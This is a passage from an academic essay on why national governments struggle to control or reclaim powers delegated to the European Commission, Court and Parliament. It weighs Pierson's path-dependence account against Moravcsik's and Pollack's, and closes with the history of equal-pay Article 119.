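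In the early 1980s the farm policy continued by default, but the Community was running out of revenue to pay for it and could raise more only if every government agreed. Britain and West Germany, the two large net contributors, could therefore demand savings. Scharpf describes the resulting compromise of 1984 as modest. Governments adopted a rather permissive quota system for milk and reduced the border payments on farm goods. The incentive to overproduce remained, and the German government promptly compensated its farmers from its own budget. Britain and West Germany used their veto over new revenue to win some concessions, but they did not get a different policy.

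### Sunk costs and the price of going back

Vetoes would matter less if every government came to want the policy gone. Pierson's other argument is that this becomes less likely with time, because people arrange their lives and businesses around the rules they have. He drew on Brian Arthur and other economists, who had identified four sources of increasing returns, a process in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive:

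- Set-up costs are large investments that people make once. A firm that has rebuilt its production line to meet a common safety standard can keep using it cheaply, but a different standard would mean paying for another rebuild.
- Learning makes people better at working with the existing rules. Much of what a customs lawyer knows would be worthless under another system.
- Coordination makes a rule more useful to each person as more people follow it. A firm that leaves a common standard by itself loses suppliers and customers who still use it.
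- Adaptive expectations lead people to back whatever they think will last. If firms expect a standard to survive, they invest in it, and their investment helps it to survive.

Pierson gave the example of American housing and transport policy after the Second World War, which encouraged people to live in suburbs and drive to work. Later governments that wanted to save energy or desegregate schools had to deal with a country already built that way.

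In his 2000 article, Pierson illustrated increasing returns with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the expected long-run share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, no single draw can change the share by even one percentage point. An accident near the beginning can therefore have a larger effect than a much bigger event later. He thought politics was especially prone to such processes because the value of a political choice often depends on what others choose, and because people with authority can use that authority to entrench themselves.

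The term "sunk costs" causes some confusion here because, to an economist, a sunk cost is money that nobody can recover, and a rational person ignores it. Daniel Nexon, replying to an essay by Orfeo Fioretos in E-International Relations' *Historical Institutionalism and International Relations*, gives the example of a couple who have spent $2,500 on the design of a house extension. They should disregard the $2,500 when deciding whether to build, but they can rationally consider the garden they would have to build over. Most of Pierson's argument still holds, because the costs that deter reversal are still to come. They include the second rebuild of the production line, the retraining, and the customers lost during the change. People may also cling to past investments irrationally, but Pierson's argument does not depend on that.

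Governments will therefore reverse a policy only if they expect to gain more than the switching cost, which grows as people adapt to the policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government would gain 2 a year from going back and has a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so the gains are worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20. If the switching cost starts at 4 and rises by 2 a year, it reaches 20 after eight years, and from then on the government will leave the policy alone. A more impatient government, with a factor of 0.8, values the same gains at only 10 and has just three years to act. Short horizons, which lead politicians to give up authority too easily, therefore also make them less willing to take it back.

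Switching costs reduce the number of governments that want a reversal as well as the number that can get one. If going back costs each of the seven governments 2, in the same units as the table, government 4 no longer wants to go back. Above 3.9, none of them does. Pierson thought political scientists had paid so little attention to lock-in because they look for conflict, which lock-in often removes.

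A government that has adapted to a policy behaves exactly like one that wanted it all along. An intergovernmentalist can also say that a government is in control if it compares the costs and decides to keep the policy. Pierson would answer that the government may be keeping a policy it would never adopt today. To tell whether a government adapted to a policy or always wanted it, a researcher needs evidence of switching costs, such as what firms would have to spend or which groups lobbied against the change and why.

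Groups that have sunk money into a policy press their governments to veto changes to it. A farmer who paid a high price for land because guaranteed prices made it profitable has a lot to lose from reform, and needs to persuade only one government to block it. The gain from cheaper food is spread over millions of shoppers who hardly notice it.

Switching costs do not always keep rising, though. Machinery wears out, contracts end and people who learned the old rules retire. A government that announces a change ten years ahead gives people time to stop investing in the existing arrangement. If enough people expect a rule to end, they will stop adapting to it, which makes it easier to remove.

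### How powers grow when nobody can take them back

Vetoes and sunk costs explain why an institution keeps a power, but not why it acquires more. A veto that protects existing policy from being reversed should also block its expansion. Tsebelis and Garrett's model partly explains the expansion, because the agent can move policy without a vote, while the governments need a vote to move it back. But the agent stops at the point beyond which the governments would agree to reverse its moves, so its gains should eventually end.

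Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and James Mahoney developed a fuller reply. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen argued that institutions often change a great deal through small steps, without anyone abolishing the old rules. Two of the processes they described apply directly to delegation.

Conversion means putting old rules to new uses. It needs no new legislation, so a reluctant government has nothing to veto. Thelen's best-known example is a German law of 1897 that gave organisations of master craftsmen the power to regulate apprenticeships. The government wanted to strengthen a conservative class against the labour movement, but decades later trade unions were helping to run the training system that had grown out of the law. The Court of Justice did something comparable in the late 1970s, when governments could not agree on common product rules. The treaty banned barriers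 to trade between member states, and the Court treated many national product rules as such barriers and disallowed them. Scharpf considers this one of the main ways judges made policy that governments had failed to make.

Layering adds new rules to old ones. It avoids vetoes because existing beneficiaries keep what they have. Scharpf found that no state in Germany's regional aid programme would accept less than its current share, so when new industrial areas began to decline, the federal government had to finance additional programmes for them. Layering can also give an agent more room to depart from what governments want. Governments gave the European Parliament legislative powers while keeping their own votes in the Council. By Tsebelis and Garrett's reasoning, requiring a second chamber to approve legislation makes it harder to correct the Commission and the Court, whether or not anyone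 intended this.

These concepts explain how an institution's powers can grow despite the vetoes, but they do not imply that the powers will grow, because an agency's opponents can also convert its rules or add a layer of supervision. Scharpf noted that as the Community's responsibilities expanded, national governments tightened their hold on its decisions, partly by creating the European Council. Conversion is also easy to claim in hindsight. To show that a court converted a rule rather than applying it to new facts, a historian has to establish what the rule's drafters meant it to do.

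Mahoney and Thelen made the theory more exact in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), where they predicted which kind of change to expect. Their prediction depends on how easily defenders of the existing rules can block change, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting those rules:

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering | Drift |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement by new rules | Conversion |

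Drift occurs when rules stay the same but changing circumstances alter their effects. Mahoney and Thelen's scheme predicts drift in the Community, because its treaties combine strong vetoes with a court that has wide discretion. But the Court's treatment of trade barriers looks much more like conversion, probably because Mahoney and Thelen were thinking of vetoes that stop a change before it happens. A government's veto over treaty amendments cannot stop a judgment, and after the judgment, any government that prefers the new interpretation can veto an amendment to restore the old one.

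### From metaphor to testable claims

Critics have also complained that "path dependence" explains too little because it can describe almost anything that lasts. In a 2008 review, Pollack found that historical institutionalists had been slow to move beyond using lock-in and path dependence as "broad metaphors" for European integration. He called the bare claim that institutions are "sticky" rather banal, and asked for hypotheses about which institutions become locked in, which do not, and by what mechanism lock-in occurs.

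In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis also challenged QWERTY, the economists' favourite example of lock-in. They argued that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak, and that if a much better one existed, somebody could have made money by persuading people to switch. Pierson replied that politics has few such entrepreneurs, because nobody can buy an inefficient institution and profit from improving it. This is a fair answer, but it means the case for political lock-in has to rest on evidence from politics rather than on the keyboard example.

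Some of what Pollack wanted was already implicit in the theory. He drew on Pierson and others to expect that institutions will become locked in when set-up costs are high, many people adapt to them and only a large majority can change them, as with national constitutions. Under the opposite conditions, past decisions should have little lasting effect. He also took from Scharpf the hypothesis that a policy should be easier to change if it expires by default, or if a qualified majority or a supranational body can amend it. A researcher can check all of these conditions before knowing how a case turned out, which the metaphor did not allow.

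Other scholars asked when institutions weaken themselves. In a formal model that Avner Greif and David Laitin built in 2004, an institution gradually changes its surroundings. It can survive larger shocks if these changes make people more willing to support it, but a small shock may eventually bring it down if they make people less willing. Pollack suggested that the Union might partly be undermining itself in this way, since public support for further integration had been falling for years, and he noted that hardly anyone had studied the possibility. In a 2015 article, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described several ways in which policies can undo themselves, such as by imposing unexpected losses on groups organised well enough to fight back. The farm policy fits this description, because its subsidies won the loyalty of farmers but made critics of the countries that paid for them.

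This work has made the argument easier to test, but most of the tests compare a few cases in which several things differ at once. Scholars can read voting rules and defaults in a treaty, but they find switching costs much harder to measure. They often infer these costs from the fact that nobody switched, which assumes what they are trying to prove. The most informative cases are therefore those where governments openly tried to reverse something despite a unanimity rule and a default that favoured the agent, and after many people had adapted to it. If governments regularly succeeded in such cases, Pierson's explanation of why gaps in control last would be wrong.

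## The opposing cases: governments keep control, or keep it where they design for it

Vetoes and sunk costs matter only if governments want to reverse something. An intergovernmentalist can agree that European rules are hard to undo and still maintain that governments are in control, because the rules mostly do what governments want. Mark Pollack takes a position between this one and Pierson's. He thinks governments control an institution closely only where they have given themselves the means to do so.

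### Quiet governments and careful agents

The intergovernmentalist case draws on Lisa Martin's observation that agents avoid provoking principals who might reprimand them. Suppose the Commission wants strict limits on lorry emissions but knows the Council would reject them. It proposes milder limits, which pass without a dispute. Someone counting disputes would conclude that the Commission gets its way, although the governments influenced the proposal without doing anything. A long list of successful proposals is therefore poor evidence of the Commission's independence unless we know what it would have proposed if nobody could stop it.

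Political scientists call these adjustments anticipated reactions. They are hard to observe directly, but an agent that fears correction should be more cautious when governments can easily correct it or have made their wishes clear.

Tsebelis and Garrett thought the Court of Justice did behave like this. It seemed reluctant to enter fields that governments regard as central to their sovereignty, for fear that they would cut its powers. But it had tried to harmonise indirect taxes in the 1960s, and it later entered debates on immigration by treating it as a human rights issue. They cite a study by Bernadette Kilroy, who found that the Court tended not to rule against certain coalitions of governments, and sometimes changed its case law after national leaders made public statements. Governments can also threaten to refuse to comply, which requires no vote in the Council.

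König (2024), in *The Dynamics of European Integration*, analysed Court decisions from 1997 to 2008. Governments can send the Court written observations on a pending case, arguing for European or for national rules. When all the observations took the same side, the Court was more likely to rule that way. Governments had little influence when they disagreed or sent no observations, and they sent none in more than a third of cases. These results support Martin where governments agree, but where they are divided, judges have the freedom that the seven-government model implies. The results may exaggerate governments' influence, however, since the side they all took may simply have had the better legal argument.

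### Did governments understand their treaties?

Tsebelis and Garrett also doubt that governments are often surprised. Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli had argued that the Court advanced integration behind a "mask" of legal reasoning, which made its rulings look like neutral applications of the law. Tsebelis and Garrett reply that if academics can see that the Court favours integration, governments can too, because they have more reason to watch. They think it more prudent to assume that governments usually understand what the Commission and the Court want, and what will follow from giving them powers.

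But a government can know what an agent wants and still be unable to stop it. In Tsebelis and Garrett's own model, the seven governments know the agent's preferences exactly, yet they cannot correct it when they must act unanimously. If Tsebelis and Garrett are right about governments' foresight, Pierson can no longer say that gaps in control take governments by surprise, but most of his explanation of why those gaps last still holds.

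Tsebelis and Garrett accept that governments sometimes get the details of a new institution wrong, but argue that governments often correct these mistakes later. Their example is codecision, a legislative procedure that the Maastricht Treaty introduced to give the European Parliament more influence. If the Council and the Parliament disagreed about a law, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side tried to agree on a joint text. If it failed, the Council could return to its own earlier text in a "third reading", and that text became law unless an absolute majority of the Parliament's members voted against it.

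A hypothetical example shows why this gave the Parliament less than it seemed to. Suppose the existing law stands at 0 on a scale of environmental protection, the Council wants 4 and the Parliament wants 8. The Council can let conciliation fail and reaffirm 4. The Parliament must then choose between 4 and 0, so it will accept 4, the Council's preferred outcome. The Parliament's veto helps it only against laws it likes less than the existing one. It could sometimes do better under the older cooperation procedure. If the Commission accepted a parliamentary amendment under that procedure, the Council could adopt the amendment by qualified majority but needed unanimity to change it.

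In 1997 governments signed the Amsterdam Treaty, which abolished the third reading. If conciliation fails now, no new law passes and the Council is left at 0 as well. The Council prefers anything between 0 and 8 to that outcome, so the Parliament can hold out for more than 4. As Tsebelis and Garrett interpret it, governments had tried to strengthen the Parliament, saw that the procedure did not do so properly, and fixed it at the next treaty revision.

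The repair is evidence that governments can learn from a mistake and change a treaty, but it is weaker evidence that they can recover control, because it gave an agent more power. Unanimity makes powers hard to recover chiefly because the agent's allies can veto the change, and in this case the Parliament's allies were the ones who wanted it. The Parliament had also been fighting the third reading for years. In 1994 it rejected a directive on telephone services that the Council had reaffirmed after conciliation failed. Governments may therefore have been confirming a change that the Parliament had already begun to force on them, much as the Seventeenth Amendment confirmed the independence of American senators.

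### Moravcsik and his critics

In his 1998 history of five major European bargains, from the Treaty of Rome to Maastricht, Moravcsik argued that governments mostly knew what they wanted and got institutions to match. Wallace, Caporaso and colleagues (1999), in *Review section symposium*, praised his research but had doubts about his conclusions. Helen Wallace thought he credited governments with too much control. She wrote that he relied heavily on evidence from politicians and officials who had taken part, few of whom were likely to admit they had been confused or influenced by the Commission.

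Her examples included Britain's contribution to the Community budget, which caused a long and damaging dispute. British ministers had chosen not to press the issue when they negotiated entry, and their successors accepted a correction mechanism that did not solve the problem. In 1970 the Commission had calculated alternative figures and sketched a formula that might have prevented the dispute, but nobody raised them in the negotiations.

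Moravcsik replied in 1999 in *The Choice for Europe*, which has the same main title as his book. He explained that he had used memoirs mainly for facts and had given more weight to sources such as verbatim records of cabinet meetings. He suspected that Britain had done about as well as a weak applicant could, and noted that new members often accept poor terms and then use their rights as members to obtain better ones. This explains the bad terms without assuming that the British made a mistake, but not why they ignored a formula that might have helped them.

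He then reasoned that if Pierson's account was right, historians should find unforeseen consequences, unexpected shifts in what governments wanted and perhaps powerful European officials. He reported finding hardly any of this. Most of the important changes integration had caused were "foreseen, indeed intentional", even if governments denied it in public. They knew that high guaranteed prices would produce farm surpluses. They also expected open markets to strengthen exporters, who would then support further opening, and majority voting to make it harder for governments with extreme views to block decisions.

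This contradicts Scharpf, who used the farm policy as his main example of a cost that governments had badly underestimated. Moravcsik later gave a reason to think that France, at least, had seen the surpluses coming. In the early 1960s de Gaulle's government wanted a common policy partly because subsidies for surplus produce would have overburdened the French budget if France had kept paying for them alone. But a government can foresee a surplus without foreseeing its size. To settle the disagreement, a historian would need the spending forecasts that ministers saw when they set the prices.

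The 1998 book was also not designed to test Pierson's claims, as Moravcsik acknowledged. It covers the major negotiations, which governments watch most closely, whereas Pierson expected governments to lose control in the years between them. Scharpf and James Caporaso raised this objection, and Moravcsik replied that he had never meant to explain everything that happens in the Community. That is a fair defence of the book, but it makes the lack of surprises at summits only weak evidence about what happens between them.

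The Court is the most important thing that changed between summits. Moravcsik conceded in 1993 that most governments had not expected this, and he called it an anomaly for his theory. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, complain that he makes such concessions and then declares the theory a success. Their most striking example comes from his 1998 book, where he estimated that the economic interests in his theory, operating alone, would have produced something close to a free trade area, with ad hoc arrangements for agriculture and currencies. Jupille and Parsons cannot see how the same theory explains the far more elaborate Union that exists.

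By 2018 Moravcsik treated unwanted consequences as a normal part of cooperation. He argued that governments build strong institutions because they expect some of their number to regret the bargain later and be tempted to cheat. A rule that never inconvenienced anyone would not need enforcing. He credited historical institutionalists with the important insight that almost all governments can agree a policy is bad and still be unable to change it. He thought such deadlock was rare, and gave the euro as the clearest example of it.

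Moravcsik's account of the euro now has much in common with Pierson's. In 1991 governments concentrated on the early gains of a more competitive currency for Germany and lower interest rates for countries with weaker currencies. They discounted the risk that some members would lose competitiveness and have to endure years of austerity. After 2010 everyone could see the damage, but outside pressure, the immediate harm from leaving and the influence of those who benefited kept every country in. He wrote that it was hard to find a state that would join if it could choose again.

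He argued that governments have kept their freedom almost everywhere else. The staff and networks around the Council have outgrown those around the Commission. Governments now handle much of their cooperation on borders, policing, defence and money partly or wholly outside the ordinary legislative process, and reluctant states can often stay out.

Historical institutionalists can object that Moravcsik sets the standard for lock-in too high. He counts a policy as locked in only if nearly all governments regret it, which excludes the case Pierson and Scharpf mainly had in mind, where governments are divided and those that benefit from the policy block a change. He also admits two exceptions, the Court and the monetary union, which are among the fields where governments have delegated most. So even on his account, governments seem to lose control when they delegate a lot.

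### Tying their own hands

Governments may never have wanted to keep control in those fields. They may have put some powers beyond their own reach to protect those powers from later governments, as Terry Moe argued of American agencies. A coalition can do this by writing detailed procedures into the law or giving officials long, secure terms. Moe added that the coalition's opponents usually have some say in the design, and may demand cumbersome rules because they want the agency to fail.

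The centre-right governments that hoped to use the single currency to discipline their successors fit the first part of Moe's argument. As Schäfer points out, they gave the European Central Bank a mandate that governments can change only unanimously, and the limits on budget deficits bound them as well as their successors.

Sometimes governments distrust their own future conduct as much as their opponents'. A finance minister who promises low inflation but controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them just before an election. Firms and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without much extra growth. The minister can make the promise credible by handing control of interest rates to a central bank that will refuse such a cut. This is the credible-commitment explanation of delegation, and Moravcsik applies the same reasoning to governments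 that don't trust one another to keep a bargain.

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, concluded that the word "delegation" was being used for two different relationships. An agent should do what its principals would do themselves if they had the time and expertise. A trustee receives authority for a stated purpose and should pursue that purpose even when those who granted the authority object. Governments should therefore choose agents who share their views, but they may want a trustee who does not, such as a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. The usual means of control would also defeat the purpose of appointing a trustee, because nobody would believe that a central bank was independent if ministers could cut its budget whenever they disliked its interest rates.

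Majone's distinction changes what counts as a gap in control. A government may be furious when the Commission takes it to court over an illegal subsidy to its national airline. But it joined an arrangement in which the Commission would do this to everybody, and it presumably still wants the Commission to stop other governments' subsidies. One government's anger is therefore a sign that the arrangement is working. Better evidence of a gap would be that most governments object to the institution's general line, or that it uses its authority for purposes they never authorized.

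Pierson accepted that politicians sometimes bind themselves deliberately, but his account differs from Majone's on what happens next. A wish for credible commitments can explain why a trustee is independent within its original purpose, but not why that purpose grows or why the arrangement survives once governments no longer have the problem that led them to create it. Trusteeship is easiest to recognise where the purpose is narrow, as with stable prices, and hardest with the Court, which interprets entire treaties and so has a large part in deciding its own purpose.

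This account also risks explaining everything after the event, because one can describe any lost power as one that governments meant to lose. To support the claim, a historian should be able to show that the founders discussed the institution's independence and wanted it for this reason. The records are good for the European Central Bank, since the finance ministers and central bankers who planned it argued openly for its independence. Even so, governments kept more influence over the bank than its legal position implies. In Moravcsik's view, it could not deal with major crises without the approval of the more powerful member states.

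### The instruments of control

Pollack asks which controls governments have over a particular institution and what the drawbacks of using them are. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, divides the controls into those that governments set in advance and those they use afterwards. They can define in advance which subjects the agent may deal with, which kinds of legal act it may use and which procedures it must follow. They can tighten these limits if the agent misbehaves, but doing so makes the agent less flexible and therefore less useful.

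Afterwards, governments can monitor the agent and punish it. They monitor it mainly through the committees of national officials that supervise the Commission, and Tsebelis and Garrett describe three types. When they wrote, the fifteen governments together had 87 votes in the Council, and a qualified majority was 62.

- An advisory committee gives its opinion by simple majority, and cannot veto the Commission's decision.
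- A management committee can refer a measure to the Council if a qualified majority opposes it. Governments with 26 votes can protect the Commission, because the others then have at most 61.
- A regulatory committee refers a measure to the Council unless a qualified majority supports it. Here governments with 26 votes can force a referral.

The same 26 votes can thus protect the Commission in one committee and obstruct it in another, depending on what happens by default. But even in the strictest committee, a referral does not stop the Commission unless a qualified majority in the Council votes against the measure. The committee can therefore raise an objection more easily than it can block the measure.

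Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, either the Council or the Parliament has had about two months to veto some of the Commission's measures, which the treaty calls delegated acts. Committees of national officials still supervise the measures that implement legislation.

Pollack lists four kinds of sanction. Governments can cut an agent's budget, although in Europe they share that power with the Parliament. They can refuse to reappoint commissioners and judges, but Tsebelis and Garrett see little sign that commissioners and judges worry about this. They can override a decision by passing new legislation, and Pollack found examples of the Council doing so in everyday policy. They can also revise the treaty to change the agent's mandate. Pollack calls treaty revision the "nuclear option" because it is extremely effective but very hard to use. He expected governments to use it rarely,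 against flagrant misconduct that all of them wanted to stop.

None of these sanctions is automatic, and each has its own voting rule, so an agent's freedom depends on which sanction governments would need. Pollack therefore sees no reason to expect a general answer about who is in charge.

Pierson could accept most of this, but he objects that governments choose the controls under the same conditions as everything else. If they are hurried, ill-informed or thinking of the next election, they will design the controls badly too. Pollack's position therefore depends on whether governments foresee problems early enough to prepare for them.

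### What governments did at Amsterdam

The Amsterdam negotiations were a good test because governments had years of notice and plenty of experience. They were moving visas, asylum and immigration, which they had handled mostly among themselves, into the part of the treaties where the Commission and the Court have their normal powers. They were also giving both institutions a smaller role in police and criminal justice cooperation. As Pollack expected, the governments surrounded these new powers with controls.

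For the first five years, the Commission had to share the right to propose laws on visas, asylum and immigration with the governments, and the Council decided most of them by unanimity. The Commission's proposals therefore had no advantage over the governments' own. After the five years, the Commission would gain the sole right to propose laws, and the Council could decide, unanimously, to start voting by qualified majority. Pollack describes the Commission as effectively "on trial" during those five years.

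The limits on the Court were more elaborate. In most fields, any national court can refer a question to it, and lower courts had done much to expand European law by doing so. On visas, asylum and immigration, governments let only the highest national courts refer questions. They said they wanted to protect the Court from a flood of cases, but the rule also excluded the lower courts, which had sent it many of its important cases. Governments also barred the Court from ruling on measures to maintain law and order or internal security. In police and criminal matters, it could answer questions from a country's judges only if that country had accepted its jurisdiction, and Britain never did.

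Governments that wanted to reduce existing powers failed. Several proposed letting member states share the right to initiate legislation in established fields, or letting the Council amend the Commission's proposals by qualified majority. The smaller states in particular resisted, because they saw the Commission's monopoly on proposals as protection against the larger ones. Britain also campaigned publicly to cut back the Court's established powers, without success. Governments had united at Maastricht to limit the effects of the Barber judgment on pensions, but they did nothing similar at Amsterdam.

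These results fit Pierson's and Pollack's accounts equally well. If governments failed to agree, their agents gained no new powers but kept the ones they had. Unanimity therefore helped the cautious governments in asylum policy, where the powers were new, and defeated them everywhere else, where the agents' allies could block changes to existing powers.

Pollack also found that governments gave the Parliament more power than his theory could explain. They extended codecision to 23 new and existing treaty articles, apparently because many of them believed that an elected parliament should have more say. He noticed that they were less generous in fields where they expected the Parliament to be much more activist than the Council. The same treaty that tightened governments' hold on asylum policy loosened their hold on a large amount of ordinary law, because a second chamber makes corrective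 legislation harder to pass.

### Do governments learn?

Jean-Charles Leygues, who worked for the Commission's president Jacques Delors, thought governments had become more careful between the negotiations for the Single European Act and those for Maastricht a few years later. Before the Single European Act, he recalled, governments had been less clear about their aims, partly because they doubted that much would follow from what they agreed. "Now they know that we mean business", he said, and they examined every proposal for its implications. His account, which Pollack quotes, describes both the early inattention that Pierson emphasises and the later learning that his critics emphasise.

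Governments later removed most of the limits on the Court. In 2004 they also agreed unanimously to move most asylum and immigration legislation to majority voting and codecision. The Lisbon Treaty, in force from December 2009, then let any national court refer asylum and immigration cases to the Court. It gave the Court its normal powers over new police and criminal justice laws at once, and over older ones after five years. The main remaining restriction is that the Court cannot review police operations or what national authorities do to maintain law and order.

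Every government had to approve these changes, so they look more like the end of a trial period that the Commission and the Court had passed than like the Court escaping from its principals. Governments also accommodated Britain, the member most likely to object, by letting it leave the older police and criminal justice measures before the Court gained full powers over them. In 2014 Britain left about 130 of these measures and rejoined 35.

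Two things make it less certain that governments were in charge throughout. First, the new powers were part of a large package, most of which came from the failed Constitutional Treaty, and a government that wanted the package might have accepted provisions it would have rejected on their own. Second, the Court had begun to work around the limits before governments removed them. The Amsterdam Treaty said that framework decisions, the main form of legislation on criminal justice, should have no direct effect in national law. In 2005, in a case about Maria Pupino, an Italian nursery teacher, the Court ruled that national judges must nevertheless interpret national law in line with framework decisions as far as possible, which gave those decisions some of the effect that governments had ruled out. If governments regret the Lisbon changes, they will need unanimity to restore the limits.

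Employment policy is a better example of control that lasted. Schäfer traces the non-binding procedure in the Amsterdam Treaty to the 1994 Essen summit, where governments agreed on common objectives that nobody could enforce. When the Commission asked for numerical targets at the 1997 Luxembourg summit, the governments refused.

The Commission still tried to gain more influence through the procedure. It and a new employment committee pressed for numerical indicators and began, in effect, to rank countries by performance. By 2000 governments had accepted annual recommendations, and at a summit in Lisbon they set targets for 2010, including an employment rate of 70 percent. The Commission had gained some room to act on its own, despite having almost no authority. But governments could ignore recommendations they disliked, even after the procedure spread to more than ten other fields.

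The governments kept this control, but the results were weak. By 2004 the Union was far short of its Lisbon targets, and the governments were calling for faster reform even though they were responsible for it themselves. A procedure that cannot make a government do anything unwelcome is of little use when governments need to stop one another from cheating, so they rarely choose one for trade or subsidies.

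It is also uncertain how far learning explains their choice. Schäfer says only that governments have "arguably" learned to avoid instruments that weaken their control, and his account includes other motives. Left-wing parties were afraid that the Union would get the credit for reducing unemployment, and conservative governments in Britain, France and Germany had opposed even the mild version until elections replaced two of them. Governments that wanted to keep employment policy national would have made the same choice without any bad experience.

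König's data suggest that, if governments learned, they did so unevenly. He uses the positions of governments and parties to measure how far the Commission can go before the legislature can override it. On competition policy, codecision raised this measure from 0.14 to 0.29, and the 2004 enlargement raised it to 0.5. He also examined about 120,000 European legal acts from 1983 to 2015. The Commission adopted about 85 percent of them under delegated authority, and he concludes that it relied on such acts more when override was harder. Governments had written subsidiarity into the treaties, the principle that the Union should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim themselves, but König finds that it hardly restrained the Commission.

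The totals should be read with caution because, by König's own classification, nearly three quarters of the Commission's measures concerned agriculture and fisheries, where many are routine, such as regulations that set import values for fruit and vegetables. The number of measures also peaked at about 4,000 a year in the early 1990s and then fell, although codecision and enlargement should have encouraged more of them. The evidence that governments made the Commission harder to override is stronger than the evidence that the Commission took advantage of this. Still, it is hard to argue that governments were steadily improving their control when they were also adding members and giving the Parliament a veto.

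### What each position predicts

Moravcsik expects the records to contain few important surprises for governments, while Pierson expects surprises to continue. If Pollack is right, governments should get better at foreseeing problems with experience, so later treaties should contain more controls than earlier ones, especially in fields similar to those where governments have already lost control.

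The accounts differ most in their predictions about reversal when some governments openly want a power back. Moravcsik would expect those governments to get much of what they want, through informal practice and opt-outs if necessary, and would suspect that a lasting failure means other governments are content. Pollack would expect the outcome to depend on the decision rule. Governments should succeed fairly often where a qualified majority can pass a new law, and hardly ever where they need a new treaty. Moe and Majone would expect reversal to be hardest where governments deliberately insulated the institution. The strongest support for Pierson's account would be a case in which governments fail to take a power back after their original reason for delegating it has disappeared.

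Moravcsik thinks the right to withdraw is real but that governments will seldom use it, because they value cooperation so highly. In 2018 he predicted that if Britain left the Union, it would leave formally but stay as close as it could to existing policies. Pollack's reasoning implies that much depends on the terms of withdrawal, such as how much notice a government must give and whether the others must consent. Governments that wanted a trustee should make leaving difficult, since an easy exit would weaken the commitment.

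Pierson also expects few departures, but mainly because the adjustments people have made would be hard to undo. A low number of exits is therefore consistent with both his account and Moravcsik's. Governments that stay in an institution they would refuse to join today are much better evidence for Pierson, and Moravcsik himself describes the members of the euro this way.

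## Did governments foresee the results? Evidence from European social policy

Pierson applied his account to social policy because that was where his opponents' account seemed strongest. Governments closely guard their control over pensions, benefits and employment law because voters value them, and most European legislation in these fields needed unanimity. Trade unions and social democratic parties, which wanted more European social legislation, had been without much influence for fifteen years. If his account could explain events even here, it would be more plausible elsewhere. He looked at equal pay, workplace safety, the social security of migrant workers and the Social Protocol of the Maastricht Treaty, but said he did not intend this as a full test.

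### The equal pay article

France asked for Article 119 of the Treaty of Rome, which promises men and women equal pay for equal work, because it already had equal pay legislation and feared competition from countries that did not. *Gender Equality Policies in the European Union* (Debusscher 2015) reports that women in the Netherlands earned 25 to 40 percent less than men for the same job, and that the Dutch government thought paying them more would be disastrous for textile exports. The negotiators did not discuss women's interests as such.

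Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, had also wanted common rules on overtime and paid holidays, which West Germany resisted. He and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer settled most of this in Paris in November 1956. West German diplomats summarised the result in *Aufzeichnung des Auswärtigen Amts über das Treffen Mollet-Adenauer in Paris* (1956). They wrote that the member states committed themselves to nothing on working hours and overtime. Governments would only state that they expected the other countries to reach French standards within a few years, and if that did not happen, France could protect the industries that suffered. The note does not mention equal pay, so it shows only that the West Germans thought they had conceded little on another part of the social bargain.

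Pierson described Article 119 in similar terms, as a face-saving concession to France that everyone considered "merely hortatory". He took the phrase from Catherine Hoskyns, who studied the Community's policies on women. But the wording of Article 119 required each state to ensure equal pay during the first stage of the common market, which ended in December 1961, and to maintain it afterwards.

The governments were slow to act. In July 1960 the Commission urged them to comply within a year, but by the following January none had replied. *Rapport intérimaire sur l'égalisation des salaires masculins et féminins* (Motte, 1961), a report to the European Parliamentary Assembly, summarised the answers they sent after a reminder. West Germany said it had examined 5,000 collective agreements and found no pay difference based only on sex. Belgium asked whether the Commission was reading the article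 more broadly than its text allowed, and the Netherlands asked what counted as equal work. France accepted the Commission's interpretation and pressed the others to act without delay. According to *Solidarity* (Warlouzet, 2026), a history based on government archives, France soon stopped pressing because the competition it had feared did not materialise.

At the end of 1961 the six governments agreed among themselves to postpone full equal pay until the end of 1964. They would hardly have postponed an obligation they considered meaningless. But they assumed they could decide together when it would take effect. The Court of Justice ruled in 1976 that the postponement had no legal force, because governments could change a treaty deadline only by amending the treaty. So the governments seem to have understood what the article required, but not who would enforce it.

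### Strikers, directives and the Court

Striking workers and a lawyer, rather than the Commission or the Court, revived Article 119. In February 1966 more than 3,000 women walked out of an arms factory at Herstal in Belgium, where they earned about a quarter less than men doing the same work. One of their leaders, Charlotte Hauglustaine, had heard about the article from a lawyer, Éliane Vogel-Polsky, at a union training session. The strike lasted three months and won only a small raise, but Vogel-Polsky went on to argue that women could rely on the article directly in court. Debusscher writes that Belgian unions refused to help her find a test case, partly because they had signed agreements that set unequal pay. She eventually represented Gabrielle Defrenne, an air hostess whom the airline Sabena had dismissed at forty, although its male stewards could work until fifty-five.

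Meanwhile, governments adopted three directives on sex equality. The first, in February 1975, extended equal pay to work of equal value, which the Commission's president had told them in 1960 was outside Article 119. The second, in February 1976, required equal treatment in hiring, training and working conditions, and the third, in December 1978, covered state social security. Pierson thought that politicians had wanted an easy symbolic response to the women's movement. He quoted Hoskyns, who found from interviews with national officials that the negotiators "had no idea what force" the directives "would prove to have".

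Debusscher, drawing on the political scientist Anna van der Vleuten, gives a different account, in which governments knew the three directives would be expensive and wanted them anyway. The Council adopted all three unanimously, despite relatively high estimates of their cost. Women's organisations, trade unionists and women inside the ministries were pressing for them, and the United Nations had declared 1975 International Women's Year. Governments also preferred common rules to different national ones that might distort competition.

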